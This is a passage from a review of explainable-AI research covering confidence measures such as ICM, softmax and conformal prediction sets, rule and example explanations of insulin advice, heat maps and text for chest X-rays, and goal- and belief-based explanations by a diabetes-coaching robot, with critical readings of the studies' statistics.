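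Van der Waa and colleagues compared the usual kinds of confidence measure on four properties. An accurate measure is high when the advice is right and low when it is wrong. A predictable measure rises steadily as the evidence for the advice grows. A transparent measure uses a method that users can understand, and an explainable measure lets the system give reasons for a particular value.

| Measure | Accurate for a single output | Predictable | Transparent | Explainable |
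|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's overall accuracy | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Softmax | Yes | No | No | No |
| Platt scaling | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| ICM | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

These ratings are the researchers' own judgements, based on earlier literature and the design of their measure. ICM meets all four conditions only if people can understand what counts as similar. This is feasible for wind speed and wave height, but for photographs the software may need another neural network to judge similarity, which would make the measure less transparent.

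The researchers tested ICM's accuracy on two standard data sets, one of heart patients and one of handwritten digits. It did about as well as the confidence values of three types of model, including softmax and Platt scaling. When the researchers changed the data abruptly, ICM adapted almost as well as a model they retrained after every new case. On the simulated ship data, it did better than a rival method that trains a second model to predict when the first will be right, and about 20 stored cases were enough. In a separate 2017 study of the ship agent, the confidence value was 87 percent accurate.

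This figure is less informative than it sounds. A value counts as accurate if it is zero or higher when the advice is right, or below zero when the advice is wrong. Values of 0.01 and 1 therefore count the same, and the test does not show whether advice with a value of 0.5 is right about 75 percent of the time. For a network that is right in 96.59 percent of cases, a useless display that always expressed confidence would score 96.59 percent on this test.

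### What operators and drivers prefer

The researchers interviewed operators of dynamic positioning systems to find out whether people understand the measure. They described ICM, softmax and Platt scaling in lay terms, then asked the operators which they preferred and had them explain each in their own words. The operators understood ICM best but preferred softmax. They said estimating confidence is difficult in their work, so they expected a good measure to be complex.

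When they saw explanations of particular values in realistic situations, they now preferred ICM's on average, because they referred to past cases and showed how each contributed. They could also reproduce ICM's reasoning for new situations more easily. When the researchers asked them to describe an ideal measure, several described one based on past cases, while others wanted to combine ICM with softmax because they thought past cases alone were too simple to be accurate.

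An online survey asked 40 people to imagine a car that advises them to turn on its self-driving mode and states how confident it is. They considered past experience with the car's advice more important than understanding how it computes its confidence. Of five ways of presenting the advice, they preferred a general summary of past experience to a forecast of future conditions or no explanation. They liked information about the current situation about as much as the summary. ICM does not provide that information by itself. To do so, it would have to explain how the current situation resembles past ones.

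The respondents also preferred the summary alone to one that included a specific occasion when the advice was wrong. Van der Waa and colleagues suspect confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports existing beliefs. They recommend including such cases anyway, since people need them to judge the advice.

Both studies concern understanding and preference. Nobody used the measure to make decisions on a ship or in a car, so neither study shows whether it improves team performance. The researchers left that question to future work.

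### Whether confidence values change decisions

Other experiments have tested whether people act differently when they see how confident an AI is. In Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, participants predicted whether a person's income was above a certain level, with advice from an AI that was about as accurate as they were. In the first experiment, some of the 72 participants saw a confidence score for each of the AI's predictions. They followed the AI more when its confidence was high and less when it was low, but the joint decisions were no more accurate. In a second experiment, nine people saw how much each feature of the person's profile had contributed to the prediction. These explanations did not have the same effect on reliance, though such a small experiment could easily miss an effect.

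People who rely on an AI more when it is confident and less when it is not may still not make better decisions, because a confidence value shows where the AI is likely to be wrong but does not provide a better answer. If an AI gives 20 yes-or-no recommendations, each with a calibrated confidence of 60 percent, about 12 will be right. A person who rejects all 20 will get about 8 right. To do better than the AI, the person must be right in more than 60 percent of these cases, which requires knowledge the AI lacks. This is unlikely if people and the AI find the same cases hard.

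Professionals might have such knowledge. In *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan (2025) asked 28 clinicians, mostly radiologists, to classify ultrasound images of breast tissue as healthy, benign or malignant. The clinicians first worked alone, then with the AI's diagnosis, then also with its probability for each diagnosis. In two further stages, the system also marked the suspected tumour. Each stage had ten images, and the AI was about 81 percent accurate.

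The clinicians trusted the AI's suggestion less when they saw a confidence value below 90 percent than when they saw none (by 0.16 points on a five-point scale). They also agreed with it less and took longer to decide. Confidence of 90 percent or more had no significant effect on trust, agreement or decision time, although Rezaeian and colleagues write in their abstract that it substantially increased trust. Showing the marked tumour along with the probabilities raised the clinicians' stress.

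Rezaeian and colleagues also report that high confidence reduced diagnostic accuracy, which they attribute to over-reliance. The evidence is doubtful. In their results table, accuracy drops by 1.5 percentage points with high confidence, which is statistically significant, and by 8.7 points with low confidence, which is far from significant. For both results to be correct, the second estimate would have to be more than 30 times as uncertain as the first, which is implausible for data from the same experiment. If two entries in the table are misplaced, the two uncertainties match almost exactly, but the larger drop could then belong to either condition. If it belongs to low confidence, difficult images could explain it without over-reliance. The clinicians also went through the stages in a fixed order, so practice may have affected the comparison.

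*Too Sure for Our Own Good* (Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, 2026) gives clearer evidence of over-reliance. In its experiment, 184 people worked on 20 logic puzzles, each with five possible answers. They answered each puzzle alone, saw advice from a simulated AI labelled with high, medium or low confidence, and could then change their answer. The advice was right for half of the puzzles. The confidence label was appropriate for eight puzzles, with high confidence for right answers and low confidence for wrong ones. It was misleading for seven and medium for the other five.

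Participants' accuracy rose by 20 percentage points after they saw advice with matching labels, but by only 2 points when the labels were misleading. People were more likely to give up a right answer for wrong advice when the label was "high", and more likely to reject right advice when the label was "low". They also rated confident advice as more useful.

The gain of 20 points is probably more than a real system could achieve. Even a well-calibrated AI is wrong on one in ten of the answers it gives with 90 percent confidence. The matching labels in this experiment had no such exceptions, so they revealed whether the advice was right. The matching and misleading labels were also on different puzzles, which may have affected the results, and no group saw the advice without labels. The experiment does show that people act on stated confidence, and that they are badly misled when it is wrong.

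People do not always accept an AI's judgement when the AI is highly confident. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025), people wrongly rejected AI judgements that were both confident and accusatory, which suggests that the content of advice can matter more than the AI's confidence in it.

People's own confidence matters too, because someone deciding whether to follow the AI has to compare its confidence with their own. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, participants were slightly surer of their decisions when the AI's certainty was high (about 5.9 on a seven-point scale) than when it was low (5.5 to 5.7). Explaining the AI's uncertainty changed neither their confidence nor how much they said they relied on the AI. ICM's main advantage over softmax is that it can explain its values, but this result suggests that such explanations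 may not affect operators' confidence or reliance.

Explanations can make people more confident without making them more accurate. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants got 37.0 percent of answers right on their own and 49.8 percent after they saw the AI's answer. An explanation then raised their confidence but not their accuracy, which was 48.8 percent. The researchers had told them that the AI was right about 76 percent of the time, so many participants would have done better to follow it more often.

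*Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (2026) suggests that aligning the AI's confidence with the person's could make the comparison easier. It proves mathematically that, for predictions with two possible outcomes, the best rule for combining the two confidences can be learned more efficiently when the alignment is perfect. The proof applies to ideal conditions, and real operators may not learn in the way it assumes.

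### Prediction sets

An AI can give a list of answers that is longer when it is less sure, instead of one answer and a percentage. The usual way to produce such a list, called a prediction set, is conformal prediction. Suppose the designers of the ship agent accept an error rate of 10 percent. They take 99 past cases and record the probability that the network gave to the correct drift class in each. They find the threshold that 90 of these 99 probabilities reach, say 0.2. For each new case, the set contains every class with a probability of at least 0.2.

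With the softmax values from the earlier example (0.67, 0.24 and 0.09), the set would be "less than 5 metres" and "5 to 10 metres". If the network gave the first class 0.95, the set would contain only that class. The method guarantees that the sets include the correct answer at least 90 percent of the time on average, even if the softmax values are poorly calibrated. The guarantee holds only if new cases come from the same kind of conditions as the past ones, so it does not cover the unprecedented storm either. Since it is an average, the sets could also include the correct answer almost always in calm weather and much less often in rough weather.

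Cresswell and colleagues tested whether such sets help people. Their main experiment had 450 participants and three tasks: recognising objects in photographs shown for 0.22 seconds, naming the emotion in Reddit comments, and deciding what type of thing a name in a Wikipedia sentence refers to. For each task, one group worked alone, one always saw the model's three most likely answers, and one saw conformal sets of varying length. The researchers made sure both kinds of list contained the right answer about equally often.

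People were more accurate with conformal sets than with lists of three in all three tasks. In the emotion task, their accuracy was 59.1 percent with conformal sets and 55.4 percent with lists of three. The length of a conformal set showed how uncertain the model was, but the sets were also shorter on average, and the experiment cannot fully separate these two advantages. Conformal sets helped most when they contained a single answer. They did not consistently help people decide faster.

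The participants relied on the sets to about the right extent. In the object task, they chose an answer from the conformal set 95 percent of the time, and 94 percent of the sets were supposed to contain the right answer. People using the sets did better than the model alone only in the object task. In the emotion task, the model's first choice was right 67.2 percent of the time, compared with 59.1 percent for people with its help. On some types of object that the model recognised poorly, people with the sets did worse than people who worked alone.

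Hullman, Wu and colleagues argue in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) that it remains unclear how useful prediction sets are, because a guarantee about average coverage has no simple relation to a decision-maker's goals. For instance, to weigh the risk of leaving the bridge, the ship's operator needs the probability of the more serious drift class, which a set with two drift classes does not give. *Human-AI Collaborative Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) proposes giving the person a larger part in building the set. The person first lists the answers they consider possible. An algorithm then combines that list with the AI's predictions, while limiting how often it drops the correct answer from the person's list.

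## Insulin advice and chest X-rays: rules, examples, heat maps and text

A confidence value or a prediction set shows how sure an AI is, but not what in the situation led to its output. In medicine, researchers have tried to explain the output with rules and examples for insulin advice, and with heat maps and text for chest X-rays.

### One recommendation explained in two ways

People with type 1 diabetes have to take insulin to keep their blood sugar in balance. The right dose before a meal depends on factors such as exercise and sleep, and a wrong dose can do short-term or long-term harm. An example from van der Waa, Nieuwburg and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating XAI*, concerns an agent that recommends a lower dose than usual on a day when the temperature is 8 degrees. If the user asks why it did not recommend the normal dose, the agent can answer in two ways:

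- **With a contrastive rule.** The agent recommends a lower dose because the temperature is below 10 degrees. Above 30 degrees, it would have recommended the normal dose.
- **With two contrasting examples.** Yesterday, at 7 degrees, the agent also recommended a lower dose, and this proved correct. Two months ago, at 31 degrees, it recommended the normal dose, which proved correct too.

Both are perceptual explanations, and both point to the temperature. The rule gives thresholds, although this one doesn't specify what the agent would recommend at 20 degrees. With the examples, the user has to guess where between 8 and 31 degrees the recommendation changes, but they show that the agent has been right before. The researchers therefore expected rules to improve understanding and examples to be more persuasive.

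### Extracting a rule with a foil tree

A neural network contains no list of rules that software could look up. The contrastive method in the PeCoX framework gets around this by fitting a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions, to the network's behaviour around a single case. Van der Waa, Robeer and colleagues (2018), in *Contrastive Explanations with Local Foil Trees*, describe eight steps. Take an invented network that recommends a higher dose than usual to a user who slept for four hours and plans no exercise:

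1. Retrieve the fact, which is "higher dose".
2. Identify the foil. The user can name it, or the software can take the network's second most likely output, here "normal dose".
3. Collect similar cases. The software varies the user's sleep and exercise and records what the network recommends each time.
4. Train the tree to separate the cases in which the network recommends the normal dose from all others. Cases closer to the user's own count for more.
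5. Find the fact leaf, the end point of the tree that the user's case reaches.
6. Find the foil leaf. This is the nearest end point for "normal dose", counting the questions in between.
7. Compare the two paths. The software removes the questions they share and merges any remaining conditions on the same feature.
8. Put the difference into words.

The tree for this user might have four end points:

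| Planned exercise | Sleep | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| More than 20 minutes | Any | Not the normal dose |
| 20 minutes or less | Less than 6 hours | Not the normal dose (fact leaf) |
| 20 minutes or less | 6 to 10 hours | Normal dose (foil leaf) |
| 20 minutes or less | More than 10 hours | Not the normal dose |

Both paths include the question about exercise, so the explanation leaves it out. It also combines the two conditions on sleep, at least 6 hours and at most 10, into one. The resulting explanation is that the network would have recommended the normal dose if the user had slept between 6 and 10 hours.

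The nearest foil leaf may cover only a few cases or classify many of them wrongly, so it is not always the best choice. A more distant leaf can give a longer explanation that holds more generally. The second most likely output may also differ from the alternative the user has in mind.

The researchers tested the method on three standard data sets with four kinds of model. The explanations contained 1.33 conditions on average, although one of the data sets, on heart disease, had 13 features. The trees agreed well with the models they explained, scoring 0.93 out of 1 on average, but a rule can still be wrong about what the model would do. For some cases in the diabetes data, the method found no difference between fact and foil. The results show that the explanations are short and fairly accurate, but no users took part, so they don't show whether the explanations help people.

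### What people learned from rules and examples

The two experiments in *Evaluating XAI* tested whether people benefit from such explanations. The researchers wrote the explanations by hand instead of generating them with foil trees, so every explanation used a suitable foil and the relevant factor. Each experiment had 45 participants, who imagined that they had diabetes. One group saw rules, another saw examples, and a third saw no explanations.

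The fictitious agent recommended a higher or lower dose than usual, based on six factors. For example, it recommended a higher dose after less than six hours of sleep, and a lower one if the user planned to drink more than one unit of alcohol. Three other factors, including mood, appeared in the descriptions but did not affect its advice.

The first experiment measured understanding. Participants saw 18 situations with the agent's advice. They then had to predict the advice for 30 new situations and pick which of three factors would decide it. Participants who had seen no explanations picked the right factor in nearly 70 percent of cases, compared with 33 percent for guessing. Those who had seen rules did significantly better than those who had seen examples or no explanations. This was partly a test of memory, since the rules had named the deciding factors. Neither rules nor examples made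 people significantly better at predicting the advice.

People who had seen rules felt they understood the agent better than people without explanations did. However, this feeling had almost no correlation with how well participants predicted the advice (−0.007), and its correlation with picking the right factor (0.192) was not statistically significant.

The second experiment, with 45 other people, measured decisions. The agent was right only 66.7 percent of the time, because some of its thresholds were wrong. For instance, a higher dose was correct above 26 degrees, but the agent advised one only above 31. In the 18 practice situations, participants learned after each decision whether it was correct. They then made 30 more decisions with the agent's advice. A rule could have helped them, because someone who remembered that a higher dose was right at 28 degrees could see that the agent's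 threshold was too high.

Rules and examples both mainly made people follow the advice more often. The evidence is stronger for examples, as the effect of rules was only just significant after the researchers excluded one participant who followed the advice just a third of the time. Neither type of explanation significantly increased the number of correct decisions. Participants also could not judge how well they recognised wrong advice, as their ratings did not correlate significantly with their results.

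| Outcome, compared with no explanation | Rules | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying the deciding factor | Better | No significant difference |
| Predicting the agent's advice | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Feeling of understanding | Higher | No significant difference |
| Following the advice | More often | More often |
| Correct decisions | No significant difference | No significant difference |

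The researchers counted how often people followed the advice but did not report right and wrong advice separately. If accuracy had stayed the same, half of the additional advice people accepted would have been wrong, as in the invented example of 100 decisions. Accuracy rose slightly but not significantly, so the explanations may have led people to accept somewhat more right advice than wrong.

According to van der Waa and colleagues, the main problem was that each explanation covered a single decision and gave no underlying reason. The user learns that the agent recommends less insulin below 10 degrees, but not why cold weather should matter. Participants said it was hard to apply the explanations to new situations, and several wanted to know the reasons behind the rules. This account is plausible, but the researchers did not test it by giving another group causal explanations. They also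 suggest that the situations may have been too intuitive for the explanations to add much.

With about 15 people in each group, the experiments could easily have missed moderate effects. The researchers chose healthy volunteers because patients' knowledge of diabetes varies widely, but patients with years of experience might recognise wrong advice more easily. Different people took part in the two experiments, so the results cannot show whether those who understood the agent better also made better decisions.

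In *Directive Explanations for Monitoring the Risk of Diabetes Onset*, Bhattacharya, Ooge and colleagues (2023) showed 51 people with diabetes and 45 health professionals a dashboard that predicts a person's risk of developing the disease. Participants preferred explanations that compared a patient's measurements with those of other patients over lists of influential features and examples of changes that would lower the risk. The study compared opinions of the explanations, so it does not show whether the explanations improve care.

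### How a heat map is made

An X-ray reaches the network as a grid of pixels, so there is no direct equivalent of rules about sleep or temperature. The usual explanation is a heat map, also called a saliency map, which colours the parts of the image that most influenced the output. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of medical images. Thirty-seven used methods that score parts of the input by importance, and the most common was Grad-CAM.

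Grad-CAM works with networks that divide an image into a coarse grid and calculate how strongly various visual patterns appear in each cell. One network for chest X-rays has a grid of 7 by 7 cells and 1,024 patterns. To explain why it detected pneumonia, the software goes through three steps:

1. It calculates how much the network's score for pneumonia would change if a pattern became slightly stronger, and averages this over all cells. The result is the pattern's weight.
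2. For each cell, it multiplies the strength of every pattern by its weight and adds up the results.
3. It sets negative totals to zero, stretches the grid over the X-ray and colours the cells by their totals.

If there are only two patterns, with weights of 2 and −1, a cell where their strengths are 3 and 1 gets a total of 2 × 3 − 1 × 1 = 5 and appears in a strong colour. A cell where their strengths are 1 and 4 gets 2 × 1 − 1 × 4 = −2, which becomes zero, so the cell stays uncoloured.

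Other methods cover part of the image and record how the output changes. In either case, the heat map shows which areas influenced the output but not what the network detected there. A coloured patch over the lower left lung could mean that the network detected an infection, or a medical device in the same place.

### Right and wrong explanations of chest X-rays

Text can describe what the AI supposedly found. *Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024) compared text with heat maps in an experiment with 85 medical students and doctors who were trained to read chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. Each looked at 80 X-rays, 20 in each of four conditions: no explanation, a heat map, text, or both. For each X-ray, the AI suggested one finding, such as pneumonia, and the participant decided whether it was definitely present, maybe present or not present.

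The AI was right 70 percent of the time. Participants thought they were working with four different AI models, but the same network made all the suggestions. Grad-CAM produced the heat maps. A language component, trained on sentences from real radiology reports, wrote the text based on the image and the suggested finding.

Three experienced radiologists judged whether each suggestion was right and rated how much correct clinical information each explanation contained. An explanation can be mostly correct even when the suggestion is wrong. For example, the text may accurately describe a cloudy area in the lung that has a different cause from the one the AI suggests. Kayser and colleagues therefore distinguish four situations:

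| | Explanation less correct | Explanation more correct |
|---|---|---|
| AI's suggestion wrong | Revealing: the poor explanation can expose the error | Misleading: the good explanation supports the error |
| AI's suggestion right | Confusing: the poor explanation casts doubt on a right answer | Convincing: the good explanation supports a right answer |

Over all cases, participants' accuracy did not differ significantly between the four conditions, but differences appeared when the researchers separated right suggestions from wrong ones. When the AI was wrong, participants were less accurate with text alone than with heat maps (by 6.2 percentage points) or with both (by 7.3 points). If the text was relatively correct, they were 10.1 percent more likely to agree with the wrong suggestion than when they saw no explanation.

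Text also made people more likely to agree when the AI was right. When the AI's suggestion was right but its explanation was less correct, participants were 6.6 points more accurate with text than with heat maps, apparently because they accepted poor text more readily than poor heat maps. This suggests text increases agreement in general instead of helping people recognise errors.

Text and a heat map together worked best in the revealing and convincing situations, where the quality of the explanation matched that of the suggestion. In these cases, participants were 6.3 points more accurate with both than with no explanation, and 7.1 points more accurate than with text alone. In the misleading and confusing situations, explanations tended to make participants less accurate. After the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons, some effects were no longer significant, but the benefit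 of combining text and a heat map in the matching cases remained.

This benefit would be difficult to use in a hospital. Showing only explanations that match would require knowing whether the suggestion is right, and then the doctor would not need the explanation. The balance between benefit and harm also depends on how often explanations match. The researchers chose cases so that good and poor explanations were about equally common, which may not be true of a real system.

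Participants' preferences did not match these results. On average, they ranked text first, text with heat maps second, no explanation third and heat maps alone last. They also estimated that the AI with heat maps was 17 percent less accurate than the AI with text, although both made the same suggestions. Participants spent 36 seconds on an X-ray without an explanation and 43 seconds with both text and heat maps.

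### Whether heat maps improve diagnoses

Other experiments with clinicians have had mixed results. The 2026 review *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* found 13 studies of how explanations affect clinicians' performance with an AI. Performance improved in five, did not change in six and worsened in two.

Some apparent benefits of explanations come from the AI's advice itself. In one experiment reviewed by Ud Din and colleagues, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5 percent without the AI, 87.7 percent with its prediction and 88.5 percent when they also saw a heat map. The last increase was not statistically significant, and 31 percent of the changes they made because of the explanations were incorrect. The review still lists the whole rise from 82.5 to 88.5 percent among its positive results for decision-making,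 so its total of 23 positive studies out of 34 probably overstates the effect of explanations. Many of the 51 studies in the review were also weak. Ten or fewer clinicians took part in 33 of them, and the review rated only eight as having a low risk of bias.

Few studies took place during real clinical work. In an emergency department, 45 physicians saw an AI's predictions and heat maps while they interpreted chest X-rays for Covid-19, but did not change their diagnoses. Another study, at three medical centres, reported a significant improvement.

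Heat maps may even make people less accurate. Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis, decision switching*, tested 94 radiographers and radiography students with X-rays of arms and hands. The AI was right on only 12 of the 21 examinations. Participants first judged an X-ray alone, then with a heat map, and finally with the AI's verdict and its confidence. When there really was an injury or disease, their accuracy fell from about 66 to 58 percent after the heat map and rose to 72 percent after the verdict. (The study's main table gives a smaller drop, from 62.7 to 58.5 percent.)

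Trust fell by 0.7 points on a 0-to-5 scale among both students and qualified radiographers, which was reasonable given how often the AI was wrong. The accuracy results are less certain because each person saw only three examinations, the feedback always came in the same order, and over 40 percent of participants used a mobile phone.

Two larger experiments tested whether explanations protect people from wrong advice. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) reports one in which 457 clinicians diagnosed acute respiratory failure. Their accuracy fell by 9.1 percentage points when a biased AI gave them advice with explanations, and the explanations did not help them recognise the bias. Ud Din and colleagues describe the other, in which 92 radiologists made 2,760 decisions. Heat maps did not reduce over-reliance on incorrect suggestions, whether they appeared alone or with numerical information about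 the image.

Some evidence also favours heat maps. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025) cites an experiment by Senoner et al. (2024) in which radiologists looked for lung abnormalities on chest X-rays. They were 4.7 percentage points more accurate with heat maps than with the AI's output alone. They were also more likely to follow the AI when it was right and to overrule it when it was wrong, so the heat maps improved appropriate reliance and didn't just make the AI more persuasive.

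A much smaller study, *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images*, reports that three radiologists improved from 96.7 to 99.9 percent and read about 25 percent faster with heat maps. But they had already seen the same scans without them, so familiarity could explain some or all of the improvement.

### Examples, highlighted areas and written reasoning

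Ud Din and colleagues found the most consistent benefits for explanations that use examples, such as similar earlier cases or an altered image that would have changed the AI's output. They suggest these explanations make clinicians compare alternatives, whereas people can look at a heat map passively. In one experiment with 16 clinicians, showing similar cases raised accuracy from 78.8 to 80.9 percent. But the strongest study in this group tested 118 people who were not medical experts. Its main results concern understanding, trust and satisfaction, and provide little evidence about diagnoses.

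In *Care to Explain?*, by Prinster, Mahmood and colleagues (2024), 220 physicians, 132 of them radiologists, interpreted chest X-rays with AI advice. According to Health Imaging's *Are providers too trusting of AI's advice?*, one type of explanation pointed to a specific area of the X-ray, and the other gave more general reasoning with similar images from earlier examinations. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) reports that radiologists were more accurate, and more receptive to the AI's recommendations, when the explanation pointed to an area. The physicians were largely unaware that the type of explanation influenced them. Together with the insulin experiments, in which examples persuaded people without significantly improving their decisions, these results make it doubtful that examples are better in general.

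The effect of text also depends on its structure. *LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy* describes a 2026 experiment by Spitzer et al. in which radiologists received advice from a language model. They diagnosed most accurately when the model set out its reasoning step by step, which also led them to rely on its advice more appropriately. A list of possible diagnoses, a format familiar to doctors, made them more likely to follow incorrect suggestions.

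### Whether a heat map reveals an error

A doctor can use a heat map to catch errors only if the map looks different when the AI is wrong. One check is whether the coloured area covers the abnormality. For bowel polyps, *The Association Between Heatmap Position and the Diagnostic Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence* found that all four algorithms it tested were more accurate when the heat map covered more of the polyp.

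In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026), a heat map's overlap with the abnormality was no evidence that the diagnosis was correct across three sites, two kinds of network and three ways of making heat maps. The results reversed depending on the site, so a hospital cannot assume that a check that worked elsewhere will work on its own images. The study did not include doctors, who might notice other signs of an error.

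Many heat maps also highlight areas with no medical relevance. In *Explainability Through Human-Centric Design for XAI in Lung Cancer Detection* (2025), a radiologist rated explanations of 60 chest X-rays from 0 (clinically irrelevant) to 3 (fully relevant). The common methods mostly received 0, and the image-based ones often highlighted healthy parts of the lungs or areas outside them. In *Multimodal Attention-Aware Fusion for Diagnosing Distal Myopathy* (2025), a study of a muscle disease, seven radiologists complained that the heat maps were too broad. Five of them fully distrusted the model and the other two tended to distrust it. An irrelevant heat map can be a useful warning only if it appears more often with wrong diagnoses than with right ones.

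People also have to pay attention to the warning. Ud Din and colleagues cite an eye-tracking study in which physicians looked at heat maps no more when the AI's advice was unsafe than when it was safe. A study of genetic syndromes, *Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool*, is slightly more encouraging. Participants' confidence fell more after wrong predictions and rose more after right ones when they saw explanations, but the estimates were too imprecise to confirm either difference.

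Many doctors still want explanations. In interviews for *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems*, radiologists named heat maps and confidence levels as the most essential information, and some also asked for reasons in text. *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis* (Wagner and Schlippe, 2026) surveyed 33 physicians, who rated a box around the abnormality combined with a written report highest. Across all types of explanation, half of the participants trusted false diagnoses.

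## A robot for children with diabetes: goals, beliefs and emotions

When a robot asks a child a quiz question, the child may wonder what the robot is trying to achieve. Answering that takes a cognitive explanation, whereas the explanations of insulin advice and chest X-rays gave the basis for a judgement. The European project PAL (Personal Assistant for a healthy Lifestyle) tried out cognitive explanations over several months with children aged 6 to 14 who had type 1 diabetes.

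According to *Socio-Cognitive Engineering of a Robotic Partner for Child's Diabetes Self-Management* (Neerincx, van Vught and colleagues, 2019), children with diabetes have to measure their blood sugar at least four times a day, count the carbohydrates in every meal and snack, and work out how much insulin to take. Parents often do this for young children, who are then badly prepared when puberty makes the disease harder to control. PAL was meant to teach children these skills earlier.

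The children met a NAO, a small humanoid robot, in hospitals and at diabetes camps. At home, they used a tablet with an avatar that looked and moved like the robot. Each child worked with a health-care professional to choose learning goals, such as recognising the signs of low blood sugar. The software offered quizzes, games, videos and tips to support those goals, and children earned coins to buy new colours and dance moves for the avatar.

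### From a goal tree to an explanation

A belief-desire-intention agent chose the robot's actions, so its designers could take explanations from its goals and beliefs. They planned its reasoning as a goal hierarchy tree, with the main goal at the top, sub-goals below it, and actions at the ends of the branches. The agent's beliefs determine which sub-goals it adopts and which actions it can take. If several actions are possible, the agent picks one at random, and if none is, it waits until its beliefs change.

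The tree in Kaptein (2020), in *Explaining Robot Behaviour*, a doctoral thesis from the project, contains nine actions. If the agent believes that the child is in the mood to learn, it adopts the goal of teaching. If it believes that the child is sad, it tries to cheer the child up. In one example, the robot tells a fictional boy called Jimmy to take dextrose, a kind of sugar, when he has a hypo (blood sugar below 4.0 millimoles per litre). To explain this, the software looks directly above the action in the tree, where it finds a belief and a goal:

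| Explanation | What the robot could say |
|---|---|
| Belief-based | "Jimmy does not yet know how to correct his blood sugar during a hypo." |
| Goal-based | "I want to teach Jimmy to cope with hypos." |
| Goal-based, with an emotion | "It would make me happy if Jimmy learned to cope with hypos." |

The last row applies the wording of a later PAL experiment to the same action. A goal higher up the tree would be less informative, because everything the robot does serves the main goal.

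Knowing the robot's goal helps someone predict that it will also ask quiz questions about hypos, while knowing its belief helps them predict that the advice will stop once Jimmy has learned what to do. PAL used machine learning to estimate what each child knew, and only a perceptual explanation could account for that estimate.

### Choosing what to mention

One action often serves many goals. Showing a child a video might help them recognise a hypo (low blood sugar), talk to friends about diabetes and eat more vegetables. In *The Role of Emotion in Self-Explanations by Cognitive Agents*, Kaptein, Broekens and colleagues (2018) propose using simulated emotions to choose which goals to mention in an explanation, as the PeCoX framework does.

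Kaptein's simulation follows a psychological theory in which emotions come from comparing beliefs with desires. If the agent wants Jimmy to learn about hypos, it simulates happiness when it believes that he has and hope when it is unsure whether he will. If Jimmy gets a quiz question about hypos wrong, this affects the goal of teaching him about hypos but not the goals about friends and vegetables, so the strongest simulated emotion is disappointment about hypos. When the agent next suggests the video, it can mention that goal, or its belief that Jimmy still has trouble with hypos. *Self-explanations of a cognitive agent by citing goals and emotions* (2018), from the same group, presents a proof of concept in which a robot or avatar plays a quiz with the user and explains its behaviour in this way.

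Whether a robot should use emotion words in its explanations depends partly on whether people use them when they explain what robots do. Kaptein tested this with 547 people in the United States. Each watched a film in which someone upset a character called Robin in a health-care setting or a museum. Robin, played by an actor, an actress or a humanoid robot, responded in one of seven ways, such as confronting the other person or accepting responsibility. Participants then wrote why Robin had responded that way, and software calculated the percentage of their words that expressed emotion.

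Emotion words appeared in 72 percent of the explanations of the robot's behaviour and 79 percent of the explanations of the actors' behaviour. But the figure for the robot overstates how often people attributed emotions to it, because the software counts emotion words no matter whose emotion they describe. One participant wrote that Robin's response to customers' frustrations was programmed. This answer scored well above the average, although it attributed frustration only to the customers and explained the response by the programming. Kaptein had also chosen upsetting situations, to find out whether people use emotions to explain robots at all, so the result is weak evidence of how people explain ordinary actions such as asking a quiz question.

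### Who prefers goals and who prefers beliefs

*Personalised Self-Explanation by Robots* (Kaptein, Broekens and colleagues, 2017) compared goal-based and belief-based explanations at a Dutch diabetes camp. The participants were 19 children aged 8 to 11 and 19 parents. The NAO robot described the nine actions in the tree and explained each one twice, once with the goal and once with the belief. Participants chose the explanation that best helped them understand why the robot had acted that way.

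Both the children and their parents preferred goals. The median child preferred them for six of the nine actions and the median parent for seven, a difference that was only just significant (p = 0.042).

Kaptein offers two explanations for the difference. Adults may care more about the purpose of what they are taught, while children may be more motivated to see things from the robot's point of view, which makes beliefs easier to understand. Both groups may have preferred goals because they knew the subject, as everyone at the camp either had diabetes or had a child with it. In earlier experiments on firefighting and cooking, people who knew the subject preferred goals and those who did not preferred beliefs.

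Later surveys found no general preference for goals. In *The Role of Perception, Acceptance, and Cognition*, Kopecka, Such and Luck asked 468 people in the UK to rate explanations of 28 actions by a household robot. The explanations gave the robot's belief, its goal or both, or only restated the action. For preparing a meal, the belief was that it was close to the usual mealtime. On a scale from 1 to 7, the median ratings work out to 6.0 for a goal and a belief together, 5.4 for a belief, 5.1 for a goal and 2.9 for a restatement. The difference between beliefs and goals was not significant.

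In a further analysis, Kopecka and colleagues subtracted each person's score for restatements from their other scores, and beliefs then scored significantly higher than goals. This adds little, because subtracting the same number from two scores cannot change which is higher. The result probably differs from that of the first test because the second compared three types of explanation instead of four.

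Goals did much worse in Wang, Calandra and Klös (2025), in *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots*. Their 33 participants, all from academic institutions, read about a kitchen robot that did unexpected things. In one case, the user asks it to put the cups from the table into the dishwasher, but it goes to the dishwasher first and opens it. Participants rated the usefulness of six types of explanation from 1 to 5:

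| Content of the explanation | Average usefulness |
|---|---|
| The circumstances that mattered for the decision | 4.38 |
| The same, plus an unnecessary further action | 4.06 |
| Many of the robot's current beliefs | 3.88 |
| Many of its current intentions | 3.34 |
| Its high-level goal | 1.59 |
| A specific action | 1.53 |

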